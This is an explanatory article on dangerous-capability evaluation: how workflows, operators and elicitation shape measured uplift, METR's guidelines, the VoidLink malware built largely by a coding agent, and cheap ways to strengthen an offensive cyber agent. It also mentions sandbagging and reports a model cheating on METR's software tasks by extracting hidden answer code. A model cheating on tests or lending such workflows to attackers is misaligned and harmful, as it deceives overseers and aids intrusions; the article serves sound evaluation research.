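# Measuring Dangerous AI Capability When the Workflow, Not the Model, Drives the Uplift

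## Models, workflows, operators and uplift

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Some evaluations also test what a model could do with nobody directing it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on how much closer a model brings a particular person or group to a specified harmful outcome, given the tools they already have. An ordinary benchmark scores the model on a set of tasks without considering who would use it. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intended, but an obedient model can still be dangerous if a criminal uses it.

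Testers cannot ethically stage the harmful act, so they use safer stand-in tasks. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the basic terms. A task has defined inputs and a criterion for success. Each attempt is a trial, and testers run several because a model's output varies between runs. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a human expert, scores the result.

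Developers test their own models, sometimes in stages. One company's safety framework, assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for in-depth tests if preliminary ones cannot rule out a hazardous capability. Governments also test models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Companies frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which keeps evaluators from mistaking a refusal for an inability. Britain's AI Security Institute studies cyber, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, according to its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Both government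 bodies have used tasks from METR, an independent nonprofit tester, according to a call for proposals from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in early 2025. The call added that outside testers already had trouble getting access to models.

Evaluation results can affect how developers train, secure and release their models. Some developers have made if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specific step, such as pausing training or tightening security, once a model crosses a capability threshold. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to assess the most serious risks of their most advanced models before putting them on the market, and to add safeguards and assess again if they find the risks unacceptable.

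The American arrangement is looser and more secretive. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, directs security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. Developers may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order creates no mandatory license. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it. The White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's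 *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a de facto licensing system.

### One task, done three ways

What a test of dangerous capability measures depends on how someone uses the model. A harmless example is adding photo sharing to an app, which Piskala (2026) uses in *Spec-Driven Development*.

The quickest way to get code from an AI is to type a request such as "Add photo sharing to my app" into a chat window and copy the code it returns. The request leaves open which file formats to accept, how large a photo may be, where to store it and who may delete it. The answer fills these gaps with assumptions, and Piskala expects many of them to be wrong even where the code looks plausible. Nearly all the work here is done by the *model*, the trained network defined completely by its weights (the numbers learned in training). A model on its own cannot run the code it writes or detect when it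 fails.

A *scaffold*, or harness, changes that. It is a program that runs the model as an agent by giving it tools to read files, edit them and run tests, feeding back the results, managing the model's memory and determining when to stop. The developer can type the same sentence as before, but now an error message leads to another attempt. Anthropic's guide states that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. yx-yan's *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart* summarizes one of the company's own examples, in which a single prompt to Claude produced a decent prototype in 20 minutes for $9, while the same prompt in a harness with three agents produced a working product in 6 hours for $200. This is one secondhand anecdote, and the longer run cost about 22 times as much. Some of the improvement may come from the larger *token budget*, the amount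 of text a model may read and write on a task, rather than the harness's design.

In the third way an expert takes charge before the agent writes anything. *Specification-driven development* starts from a document that states what the software must do: accept JPEG and PNG files up to 10 megabytes, let only the uploader delete a photo, shrink large images on arrival. A technical plan follows, covering storage, interfaces and data. The expert then splits the plan into small tasks, has an agent build each one, and checks each piece against the specification before moving on. The splitting is called *decomposition*, and the arithmetic behind it is simple. Suppose a job has ten parts and a model gets each part right 80% of the time. In a single pass, all ten come out right about 11% of the time. If a check after each part allows one retry, each part succeeds 96% of the time and the whole job about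 66%, with the same model. (This assumes that the parts fail independently and that the check never errs. Where checking is slow or unreliable, decomposition buys much less.)

The *workflow* is the whole procedure, including the scaffold, specification, subtasks, checks and human review. A *system* is a model and its workflow. The *operator* is the person directing the system, who may be anyone from a novice to an expert.

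These distinctions are less clear in real projects. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 active public code repositories. Agents drafted most of the specifications, while people supplied the intent and corrected the drafts. Nearly everyone relied on tests that agents had also written. An operator can therefore write little and still have a large effect. For example, a developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) asks the agent for a plan and no code, then reviews the plan before letting the agent proceed. *From Prompt to Process* (2026), a comparison of tools for this kind of work, cautions that code and tests can still diverge from a good specification without further checks.

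Most of the people Agarwal and colleagues heard from thought that specifications made agents more reliable. They could not tell how much of the improvement came from the specifications and how much from better models released in the same months. One team wrote on Reddit that after months of use it could not prove the code had improved. Separating the two effects requires changing the workflow while keeping the model the same.

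### Notation

Let Y(m, w, h) be the chance of success at a given task with model m, workflow w and operator h. The task, the deadline and the standard of success stay fixed. The token budget and the number of attempts belong to w. Here are invented figures for the photo-sharing job, with one model and a deadline of a day:

| Way of working | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 50% |
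| Single question, answer copied out | 5% | 10% |
| Agent in a simple scaffold | 20% | 55% |
| Specification-driven development | 25% | 80% |

*Uplift* is the success rate with the model minus the success rate of the same operator without it:

Uplift = Y(m, w, h) − Y(no model, w₀, h)

Here w₀ is the way that operator would otherwise work, with a search engine and ordinary software. With specification-driven development, the uplift is 30 percentage points for the expert and 25 for the novice. Uplift can also be negative, as when an expert who has to rely on one copied answer does 40 points worse than under w₀. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

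Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, instead define uplift as a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. On the figures above, the expert's ratio is 1.6 and the novice's is infinite, because the novice starts from zero. The ratio therefore ranks the novice's gain above the expert's, the reverse of the ranking by difference. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning flag for a wholly new capability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar point about states, which may gain little relative to what they can already do, although a modest gain may matter more in their hands. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users and level of expertise.

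The table also shows an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Moving from the simple agent to specification-driven development adds 5 points for the novice and 25 for the expert, so no single number describes the workflow's effect here.

*Elicitation* is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training, to bring out the best a model can do. The *elicitation gap* is what they missed:

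Elicitation gap = max over feasible w of Y(m, w, h) − Y(m, w_tested, h)

If the testers ask the model a single question and an expert could have used specification-driven development, the gap is 80 − 10 = 70 points. If the testers use the simple agent instead, the gap is 25 points. Some gap is normal. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have.

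What counts as feasible in that definition depends on the actor. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field and the computing power they can afford, so a workflow that is feasible for a state may not be for a lone amateur. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, changes the weights and so strictly produces a new m, but testers commonly count it as elicitation. Outsiders can also fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

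### What "this model cannot do X" leaves out

Claims about dangerous capability usually mention only the model. "This model cannot do X" means that Y(m, w, h) stays negligible for every feasible workflow and every operator of concern, but a test measures Y for only one or a few combinations. A tester who asked a single question would see 10% and might well report that the model cannot do the job, although the same weights give 80% elsewhere in the table. No number of failures under one workflow can prove that a model cannot do something, because a single success under another would refute it. Positive claims are limited in the same way, since a demonstration by an expert doesn't show what a novice could do.

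Low scores are easy to misread. A system that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and one success is enough for an operator who can recognize it. Anthropic also warns that when a leading model fails every one of many trials, the usual cause is a broken task rather than an incapable agent.

The EU's code applies to models and explicitly not to systems, but assessing m under the code also involves w and h. Its signatories accept that an assessment should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing power available in use. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes the code's further requirement that elicitation match both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected context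 of use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer half marks on this requirement because the company listed its elicitation methods without relating them to what attackers could do.

### What to test

Testers can measure dangerous capability in three main ways when the workflow drives the uplift. They can test the model with the strongest elicitation they can manage, and treat the result as an estimate of the most that others could get from it. They can test the model and workflow together, using the kind of specifications, decomposition and checks that a capable operator would build. Or they can give some people the model and others only ordinary tools, and measure what each group achieves.

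Their supporters disagree about how much a change of workflow can alter a fixed model's results, how much of an expert's success with a system comes from the expert's own direction, and whether any test before release can establish an upper limit on what people will achieve with workflows invented afterwards.

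## The case for testing the model with strong elicitation

The main argument for testing the model is that its developer can decide whether to release it, but has little control over what people build around it afterwards. Whoever makes that decision therefore needs a result about the model. Workflows are also too numerous to test one by one. Five prompts, five scaffolds, five ways of splitting up a job and five token budgets make 625 combinations, and new scaffolds would add more.

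The tester doesn't need all 625, though. The worst case is the maximum of Y(m, w, h) over the feasible workflows, so one workflow close to that maximum is enough to estimate it. If a capable team can't get the model to do something dangerous in the best workflow it can build, a less capable attacker with the same model shouldn't be able to either.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines dangerous capability as how far a model could advance an adversary along a path to misuse. Realized harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the model's output.

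Such a test is also fairly cheap. METR (2024) designed an example protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, and intended it to be something a developer could specify in advance and an outsider could audit. If the team is better than any real attacker, the developer errs on the safe side by taking some precautions it did not need.

OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, aims to approximate everything an adversary could extract from a model, using the best scaffolds available and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, an open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model for dangerous capability, as an attacker would, before releasing it. On most biology benchmarks, an existing open-weight model already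 scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss, and the fine-tuned version was at best marginally ahead of the strongest existing open-weight models. OpenAI gave these findings as part of its reason for the release.

### Standing in for the attacker

The argument depends on the testers being at least as good as the people they imitate. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, calls this *human-bounding elicitation*. The developer replaces a human adversary with a stand-in who is at least as dangerous, and whether the bound holds depends on "a comparison of labor and skills". In the essay's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists together, and each member is probably more skilled than any of them.

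The essay distinguishes human-bounding elicitation from *generalization-bounding elicitation*, which concerns the model's own behavior. A model might deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging), then encounter an input in deployment that triggers the dangerous behavior. Testers would have to worry about this even if there were no human attackers. The choice between testing models, workflows and people depends only on human-bounding elicitation.

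The comparison of labor and skills is reliable only while the model and the tools around it stay fixed. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a team that could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which will keep inventing scaffolds and training methods after the test. It recommends forecasting these improvements and repeating the evaluation as they arrive. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also considers the release of a new agent framework a reason to test again. It helps that the contractors can read the same published research as the terrorists.

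### METR's guidelines of 2024

METR's protocol concerned agents that could do serious harm from start to finish without a human bottleneck. METR published elicitation guidelines alongside it in March 2024. Evaluators may try out improvements on a development set of tasks, but the score comes from a separate test set.

Testers first fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. They then give it their best scaffold, which at a minimum lets the model reason in writing, run commands, see the output and keep track of a long task. If they have several versions of the model or the scaffold, they use whichever performs best. METR expected a new model to handle basic agent work at least about as well as its predecessors.

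Next they read through the failures and sort them by how easily better elicitation would remove them:

| Kind of failure | Example | What evaluators do on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| "Real" | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Let the failure stand |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or let it stand after trying to fix it on the development set |

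A spurious failure is one that a bug fix or a little training would remove on almost any task. Refusals are also spurious failures. METR counted runs with these failures as successes because it wanted to estimate what a moderate amount of further work would achieve without making evaluators do all of it.

"Real" failures have no obvious fix. Evaluators try to reduce them on the development set and accept whatever remains. They can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure, or once they have dealt with the five biggest causes and new ones keep appearing.

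METR argued that if a developer's own team cannot get much more out of a model in a month, this is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But it cautioned that the team may have missed a simple trick through bad luck, and that general progress with agents may later make it easy to achieve gains that now take a lot of work.

The guidelines also contain checks on the evaluators. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that they have fitted their scaffold too closely to the development tasks. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If rerunning or excluding some runs lowers the total significantly, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. It recommends trying the whole procedure on a familiar model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score is about right.

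At the end, evaluators read every test run that fell short of full marks and write down why it did. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to prove them wrong. METR had not yet used this method for a full evaluation, and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

### The safety margin

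Evaluators also declare that their *safety margin* is large enough. The safety margin is an amount added to the measured score to cover improvements that the testers did not find or that will come later. The developer compares this adjusted score with the threshold for taking precautions.

METR's scoring method makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 runs from one to four minutes, and each level after that covers tasks four times as long. Adding up the average success rate at each level gives a total L, which converts into a time horizon:

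H = 4^L / 60 hours

One of METR's illustrative models succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none above them. Its L is 3.34 and its horizon is about 1.7 hours. Adding a margin of half a level doubles the horizon to 3.4 hours, and adding a full level quadruples it to 6.8 hours. With an invented threshold of four hours, the model passes under the smaller margin but fails under the larger one.

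The size of the margin can decide the outcome, and in 2024 nobody had a firm basis for choosing it. METR would offer only one very cautious cutoff. If a model's measured horizon was under an hour, METR thought the risk of catastrophe was unlikely to exceed 0.1%, even if the developer then scaled the model up fourfold.

### How much was left to elicit from GPT-4

To estimate roughly how large a margin should be, METR measured how much one model gained from OpenAI's post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, and how much it gained from METR's own work on the agent around the model.

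The test consisted of 195 tasks in 12 families, including fixing faulty servers, building small web services and answering hard science questions. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, at least ten times what an efficient solution should need.

METR first kept a simple scaffold, which could run commands and Python code, and tested it with three successive versions of GPT-4: the raw model, the original release and the June 2023 update. The success rate rose from 5% to 30%, a gain that METR gives as 26 percentage points before rounding. METR then kept the June model and improved the scaffold in three steps. It switched to OpenAI's chat format, then added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the last version, the agent generated eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947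 human ratings, picked the best. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

These results strongly supported the case for testing the model. OpenAI's post-training had improved performance about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and a tester who receives the finished model already has that improvement. The further gains from elicitation looked modest, despite real effort by professional agent developers. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. If a competent team gains only a few points from weeks of work, an attacker presumably won't gain fifty, and a moderate safety margin will be enough.

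The result was imprecise, however, because each success rate after post-training had an error of about 6 points either way. If the two errors were independent, the true gain from METR's agent work could have been anything from about zero to 16 points, and 16 points would be a large improvement on 30. METR had also tried only some of the known techniques and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service. It expected that much more improvement was possible.

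The choice of tasks also limits what the result shows. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the weight, and cybersecurity made up 2%. METR had picked tasks that it expected to be moderately difficult for its agents, which may have exaggerated the differences between the agents. On the other hand, OpenAI had presumably already optimized GPT-4 for ordinary tasks like these, so there might have been more easy gains on dangerous ones.

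The larger problem is that both the models and the workflows have changed. GPT-4's success rate leveled off within 500,000 tokens, and METR remarked at the time that agents made poor use of much larger budgets. In more recent cyber tests, UK AISI found that raising the token limit meaningfully lengthened the tasks its models could do. A scaffold that keeps an agent working for days had little to offer a model that ran out of ideas early. Nor did METR's experiment include specification-driven development. It measured the gain from better agent software with nobody directing it. (For software of that kind the finding may have lasted: METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports no advantage for two commercial scaffolds over METR's own.)

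### Elicitation practice since then

The AI Security Institute made elicitation standard procedure in 2025, when its evaluation scientists wrote a checklist for all the institute's teams. For experimental design, researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into the tuning. They report their work in a common format, including what did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. The rest of the checklist covers the craft of writing prompts, building scaffolds, fixing egregious failures and making sure the model uses its tools properly. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of this craft as norms that will change with experience.

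Its list of techniques includes prompting a model to break a task down and having groups of agents criticize each other's work. A tester who elicits thoroughly is therefore already testing a good deal of workflow, and the main thing missing is the expert's specification.

UK AISI has also gone further in sorting failures. It points out that a pass rate shows how often an agent failed but not why. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers checked 6,390 records of test runs for refusals, faulty tool use and other problems. METR had asked evaluators to read each imperfect run, which is hard to do by hand at that scale.

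Governments now have joint guidance as well. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the British checklist and on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The network has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union. Under its guidance, evaluators explore freely with two to five questions, tune their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the total, and keep the last 20–30% for the reported score. The network considers tuning on the same questions that produce the score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also wants evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded, how much reasoning effort they allowed the model, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

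The network accepts that an evaluator interested in typical performance may elicit only as much as the question requires, rather than seek the maximum. The network's document does not cover agent evaluations, where workflow matters most, and refers readers to other guidance for those, including METR's 2024 protocol.

METR has since run into a problem that its guidelines covered only briefly. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks, with access to a "railfree" version of the model and OpenAI's guide to setting up its Codex harness. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered neither figure robust and relied instead on the long-term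 trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. More elicitation would not have helped much, because the uncertainty was about what to count as a success.

METR still evaluates individual models, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes a broader assessment, in which developers share evidence about internal incidents, whether their agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up their research. METR has also spent much of 2026 reviewing developers' risk reports and testing the systems that monitor their agents.

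### When the attacker knows the field better

One objection is that testers may be excellent at building agents and still know less than the attacker about the attacker's field. METR's method of sorting failures is open to this objection. Its guidelines count a failure as "real" if the model lacks domain knowledge or a hint that applies only to the task at hand, and evaluators let such failures stand on the test set. That makes sense for an agent working alone, which was the danger METR had in mind, but an expert who directs the work can supply the missing hint in a sentence.

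In the invented figures for the photo-sharing app, a novice with a simple agent succeeds 20% of the time, or 28% with METR's 8 points added as a margin. An expert using specification-driven development reaches 80% with the same model. Some of that gap comes from the expert's own skill, but a tester who reported 28% as the worst case would still badly underestimate what could happen.

One reply is to hire testers who know the field, so that Redwood Research's comparison of labor and skills covers specialist knowledge too. This should be feasible when the adversary is a lone amateur or a small group, but it is much harder when the adversary is a state, which may employ more specialists than any testing team and give them more time. The testers also need both specialist knowledge and experience building agents, since a specialist who has never built one may get little out of the model.

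Outside reviewers can fill some of the gaps. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. Following one of them, OpenAI trained the model on material closer to a benchmark on errors in biology procedures. But OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days, and its threat model covered only actors with few resources. The review did not cover the possibility that a biology start-up would retrain the model heavily and publish the result.

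Opening the testing to a crowd is another way to widen the pool. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, point out that some earlier evaluations "dramatically underestimated" what AI could do in cyber tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes how Google's Project Naptime corrected one such underestimate, reaching a 100% success rate on a class of memory attacks after adjusting the set-up. Palisade Research, which ran the contests that Petrov and Volkov studied, recommends such contests as a supplement to ordinary benchmarks. A crowd will try more workflows than one team can, but the right specialists may not turn up.

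The other reply is to enlarge the safety margin. A margin can allow for what evaluators still don't know, but someone has to choose its size. METR's 8-point figure measures what agent builders added on general tasks, so it can't be used to estimate what a specialist would add on a dangerous one. With a margin wide enough for every specialist, evaluators might flag nearly every model.

METR's protocol offers a way to make a wide margin practical. If a model crosses a cautious threshold, the developer pauses and runs a better-targeted evaluation before taking any expensive precautions, so a false alarm causes only a delay. METR also recognized the risk that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to produce the result it wants.

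A tester can also make a narrower claim. *FUSE* limits its results to an adversary with general scientific literacy, no expertise in the field and no laboratory, and it excludes agents that work alone for long periods. A bound on what that person could do with a model is much easier to defend, but it does not cover a specialist with their own workflow.

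## The case for testing model and workflow together

A limit that doesn't cover a specialist with their own workflow may leave out the attacker who matters most. Some people would therefore build the whole system that a capable attacker would run, and report a result for the model and workflow together.

Attackers already use models inside scaffolds. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), from a security vendor's research arm, describes several criminal operations that relied on Claude Code for campaigns lasting weeks. Claude Code is Anthropic's commercial coding agent, which runs a model inside a scaffold.

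Workflows are also easy to change and very easy to copy. Training a leading model takes a large company and a lot of money, but anyone can rewrite a specification in an afternoon. RAPTOR, a legitimate open-source tool for security researchers, turns a general coding agent into a specialist using little more than a set of text files. Once somebody publishes a workflow like that, others can use it without repeating the work of developing it.

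Supporters of system testing add that a score for the model alone describes something nobody uses. A tester has to put the model into a scaffold to get a score on any long task, so the score already measures a system, perhaps one that the tester picked for convenience. In the photo-sharing example, the expert's success rate with one model ranged from 10% to 80% depending on the workflow. A reader would learn much more from seeing each figure with its workflow than from seeing any one of them reported as "the model's" score.

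Thorough elicitation already covers much of what testing the model and workflow together would. The main difference is how testers treat knowledge of the field. Under METR's guidelines, a failure caused by the agent's lack of this knowledge still counts, whereas someone testing the whole system would include the knowledge in the specification.

### VoidLink

The fullest public record of an attacker working from specifications concerns VoidLink, a malware framework for Linux servers. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), published on January 13, credited it to several developers who were highly skilled in multiple programming languages and knew operating systems in depth. A week later, the firm's *VoidLink* (2026) concluded that the framework probably had only one developer, and that an AI agent had written nearly all of the code.

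The new evidence came to light because the developer had mistakenly left a directory open on a server. It contained source code, planning documents and helper files that the coding tool had saved automatically. The analysts used these files to reconstruct most of the process.

In late November 2025, the developer started a project in TRAE SOLO, the paid agent in a commercial coding tool from ByteDance. They supplied an outline of the architecture and a small existing codebase, and asked first for a design and a work plan. The plan divided the job among three imaginary teams, Core, Arsenal and Backend, each with its own programming language. It contained the documents a real software department would produce, including coding standards, lists of features, criteria for accepting each feature as finished, and a schedule of sprints, which are short blocks of work that each end with something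 usable.

The agent then built the framework sprint by sprint. Each sprint ended with working code that the developer could test, save, and return to if the agent broke something later. The developer could also correct the specifications before the next sprint. Check Point Research compares the developer's role to a product owner's, the person on a software team who decides what to build and whether the result is good enough.

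The earliest planning document is dated November 27. A test report dated December 4 describes a working program of more than 88,000 lines. That is about 12,600 lines a day, far more than one person could write by hand. By then, someone had also uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. The code followed the written standards so closely that the analysts had little doubt the agent had worked from them.

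The analysts then tried part of the workflow themselves by giving the recovered specifications to a model in the ordinary version of TRAE and having it implement them one sprint at a time, with tests for each feature. The model gradually produced code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. They reported that the choice of model still affected the code's quality and style, but that precise specifications left the model less room for interpretation.

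This was only a partial replication. The design documents already existed, so the analysts skipped the design step, where the developer's own knowledge may have mattered most. They also reported no success rate and no comparison with vaguer instructions. They did show that a good set of specifications can let another user reproduce much of a project.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) concludes more broadly from the case that the critical difference is "AI methodology combined with domain expertise". Most people on the crime forums it surveyed still asked a model for malware as if typing a search engine query, and their efforts remained fairly unsophisticated. The digest considers the spread of structured workflows more important than which model or platform attackers choose. It adds that the most capable users leave few traces on open forums,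 so the forums may be a misleading guide to how common these methods are.

### What one case can support

VoidLink shows that a system of this kind can produce a large, working piece of software. The first report provides a rough blind test, since experienced analysts examined the software without knowing how the developer had made it and thought a skilled team had built it. It is much harder to tell how much the workflow contributed.

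According to the January–February digest, the developer finished a 30-week project for three teams in under a week. The 30-week figure was not measured. It comes from planning documents that the AI wrote, the earliest of which gives 20 weeks. Neither figure is an estimate of how long this developer would have taken without AI, and an experienced programmer reusing familiar code might have needed much less time than either.

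It is also unclear how much already existed when the week began. Check Point Research describes the starting codebase as minimal and believes that the agent rewrote it completely. However, Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, found victims dating back to September 2025, more than two months before the first planning document. According to Talos, those victims had version 1.0, and the November documents concern version 2.0. If so, the week produced a rewrite of something that already worked. Talos gives a development time of about two months.

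A researcher who worked on the VoidLink case told the podcast Cybersecurity Today that the first sample contained the words "version 3". But Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) treats the uniform "v3" labels on the framework's components as a sign of AI-generated code, so the number may not mean that earlier versions existed.

A larger problem is the lack of a comparison. In the notation used for the photo-sharing app, VoidLink is a single observation of Y(m, w, h). Measuring the effect of the workflow would require the same developer to use the same model with only unstructured requests. Measuring the uplift would require the developer to do the job without a model. The forum users are a poor substitute for either comparison because they differ from VoidLink's developer in skill as well as method, and often in the model they use.

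The digest's own evidence suggests that the model matters too, and that a structured workflow needs one good enough to follow it. Criminals who tried running open-weight models on their own machines generally found them disappointing and went back to commercial ones. RAPTOR's documentation compares several models at one kind of security programming within its framework. The commercial models consistently produced code that compiled, while the locally run models were "often broken".

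VoidLink is also unusual in how it was discovered. Analysts noticed it because it was impressive, and learned how it was made because its developer carelessly left directories exposed. Other people may have used the same method and produced 88,000 lines of useless code, or succeeded without exposing their directories. Check Point Research finds the second possibility unsettling.

The company also has a commercial interest in the story. It ends its first report on VoidLink by naming the products that protect against it, and in the second it announces a new era of AI-generated malware. That interest is a reason to discount the dramatic language, but not to dismiss the recovered files. Analysts at other firms also found signs of AI authorship in samples or source code, although those firms sell security products or services too.

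### The developer's skill

If only experts can make a system work, fewer people can do harm with it. The analysts who studied VoidLink disagree about how much its developer knew.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, published its analysis four days before the planning documents became public. It estimated a 70–80% probability of AI assistance from the compiled program alone. It thought the most likely author was a skilled developer who supplied the architecture and security expertise and used AI to speed up the routine parts. The technical comments were precise and written in native Chinese, and many design choices seemed to reflect practical experience.

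Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* draws on a separate leak of source code for one part of the framework, including ten successive versions of a single component. Some comments in the code read like a model thinking through alternatives, and others explained basic points that an experienced programmer in this area would not write down. There were also signs that a person had tested the code on real systems. Elastic concluded that the developer set the requirements and did the testing, while the model wrote the code and fixed it in response to errors. In its view, someone who understands the concepts but could not write such low-level code from scratch can now get working results this way.

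In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing sees even less human involvement. The program's startup messages number its phases up to eight, but they skip phase seven and label two different functions phase five. Downing thinks the model wrote these parts in response to separate prompts and that nobody checked them against each other. The program also contained debugging messages that a professional would normally remove. Downing concludes that there was little oversight and that making such software now takes less skill.

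The untidiness is weaker evidence than it looks. Downing examined one of the samples that Check Point Research had listed in January, and the company had described many of its samples as unfinished builds. An expert working in a hurry might also leave code that untidy. Sysdig's and Elastic's accounts are easier to reconcile, since a person can know what good malware should do without being able to program every part of it. The researcher on Cybersecurity Today said VoidLink contained nothing technically new and stood out because it was so well engineered. That fits a developer who knew the field and used the agent mainly to do the work of building it.

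### What $36 of computing can add

One case cannot show how cheaply an attacker could improve a workflow, but Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested this directly. They imagined an adversary with an open-weight model, a published scaffold for hacking puzzles and 8 GPU-hours on H100s, a type of high-end AI chip. That much computing cost less than $36. The adversary had no expert advice and no stronger model to consult, but could change five things:

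- how many separate attempts the agent makes at a task
- how many steps it may take within each attempt
- the instructions for the task, which the model revises after reading its last failed attempt
- the model's weights, by fine-tuning it on its own successful attempts
- the design of the scaffold, which the model revises according to how earlier designs scored on practice tasks

All of these except the fine-tuning are changes to the workflow.

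The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. The final test was 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students, in which the agent proves it has solved a puzzle by finding a hidden piece of text. On average, the original agent solved 58% of them in a single attempt. The best use of the budget raised this by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

The best method was to revise the instructions after each failure, for at most 15 rounds within the budget. The comparison somewhat overstates this method's benefit, because the baseline allowed only one attempt. The same budget would have allowed up to 33 attempts without revision, and Wei and colleagues found that repetition alone also raised the success rate significantly. Much of the 40% therefore probably came from trying again, but revising the instructions did better than repetition, so some of it came from learning from mistakes.

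Redesigning the scaffold took more compute. Each new design took about 2 GPU-hours to try on the practice tasks, so 8 GPU-hours were enough for only about three designs and a final test. The search found better scaffolds, but the scores varied so much that it was hard to tell which designs were improvements. Fine-tuning took surprisingly little compute. Training on just 33 successful runs raised performance on the test puzzles and used 7.1 GPU-hours in total, including the test.

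These results partly support the claim that workflows are cheap to improve. Persistence and better instructions cost very little, but an automated search for a better design cost much more, at least with this model. An expert who already knew a good design could have skipped the search.

Whether persistence helps also depends on the target. Attackers working on a file on their own computer can start again as often as they like. A live network may lock an account after a few wrong passwords, so an attacker might get only one attempt. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing these two situations separately. When they allowed only one attempt, giving the agent more than 40 steps brought no further improvement. They also recommend that evaluators keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score levels off, and show that it has. Several of the earlier evaluations they reviewed allowed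 repeated attempts, but none let the model revise its instructions, retrain or redesign its scaffold.

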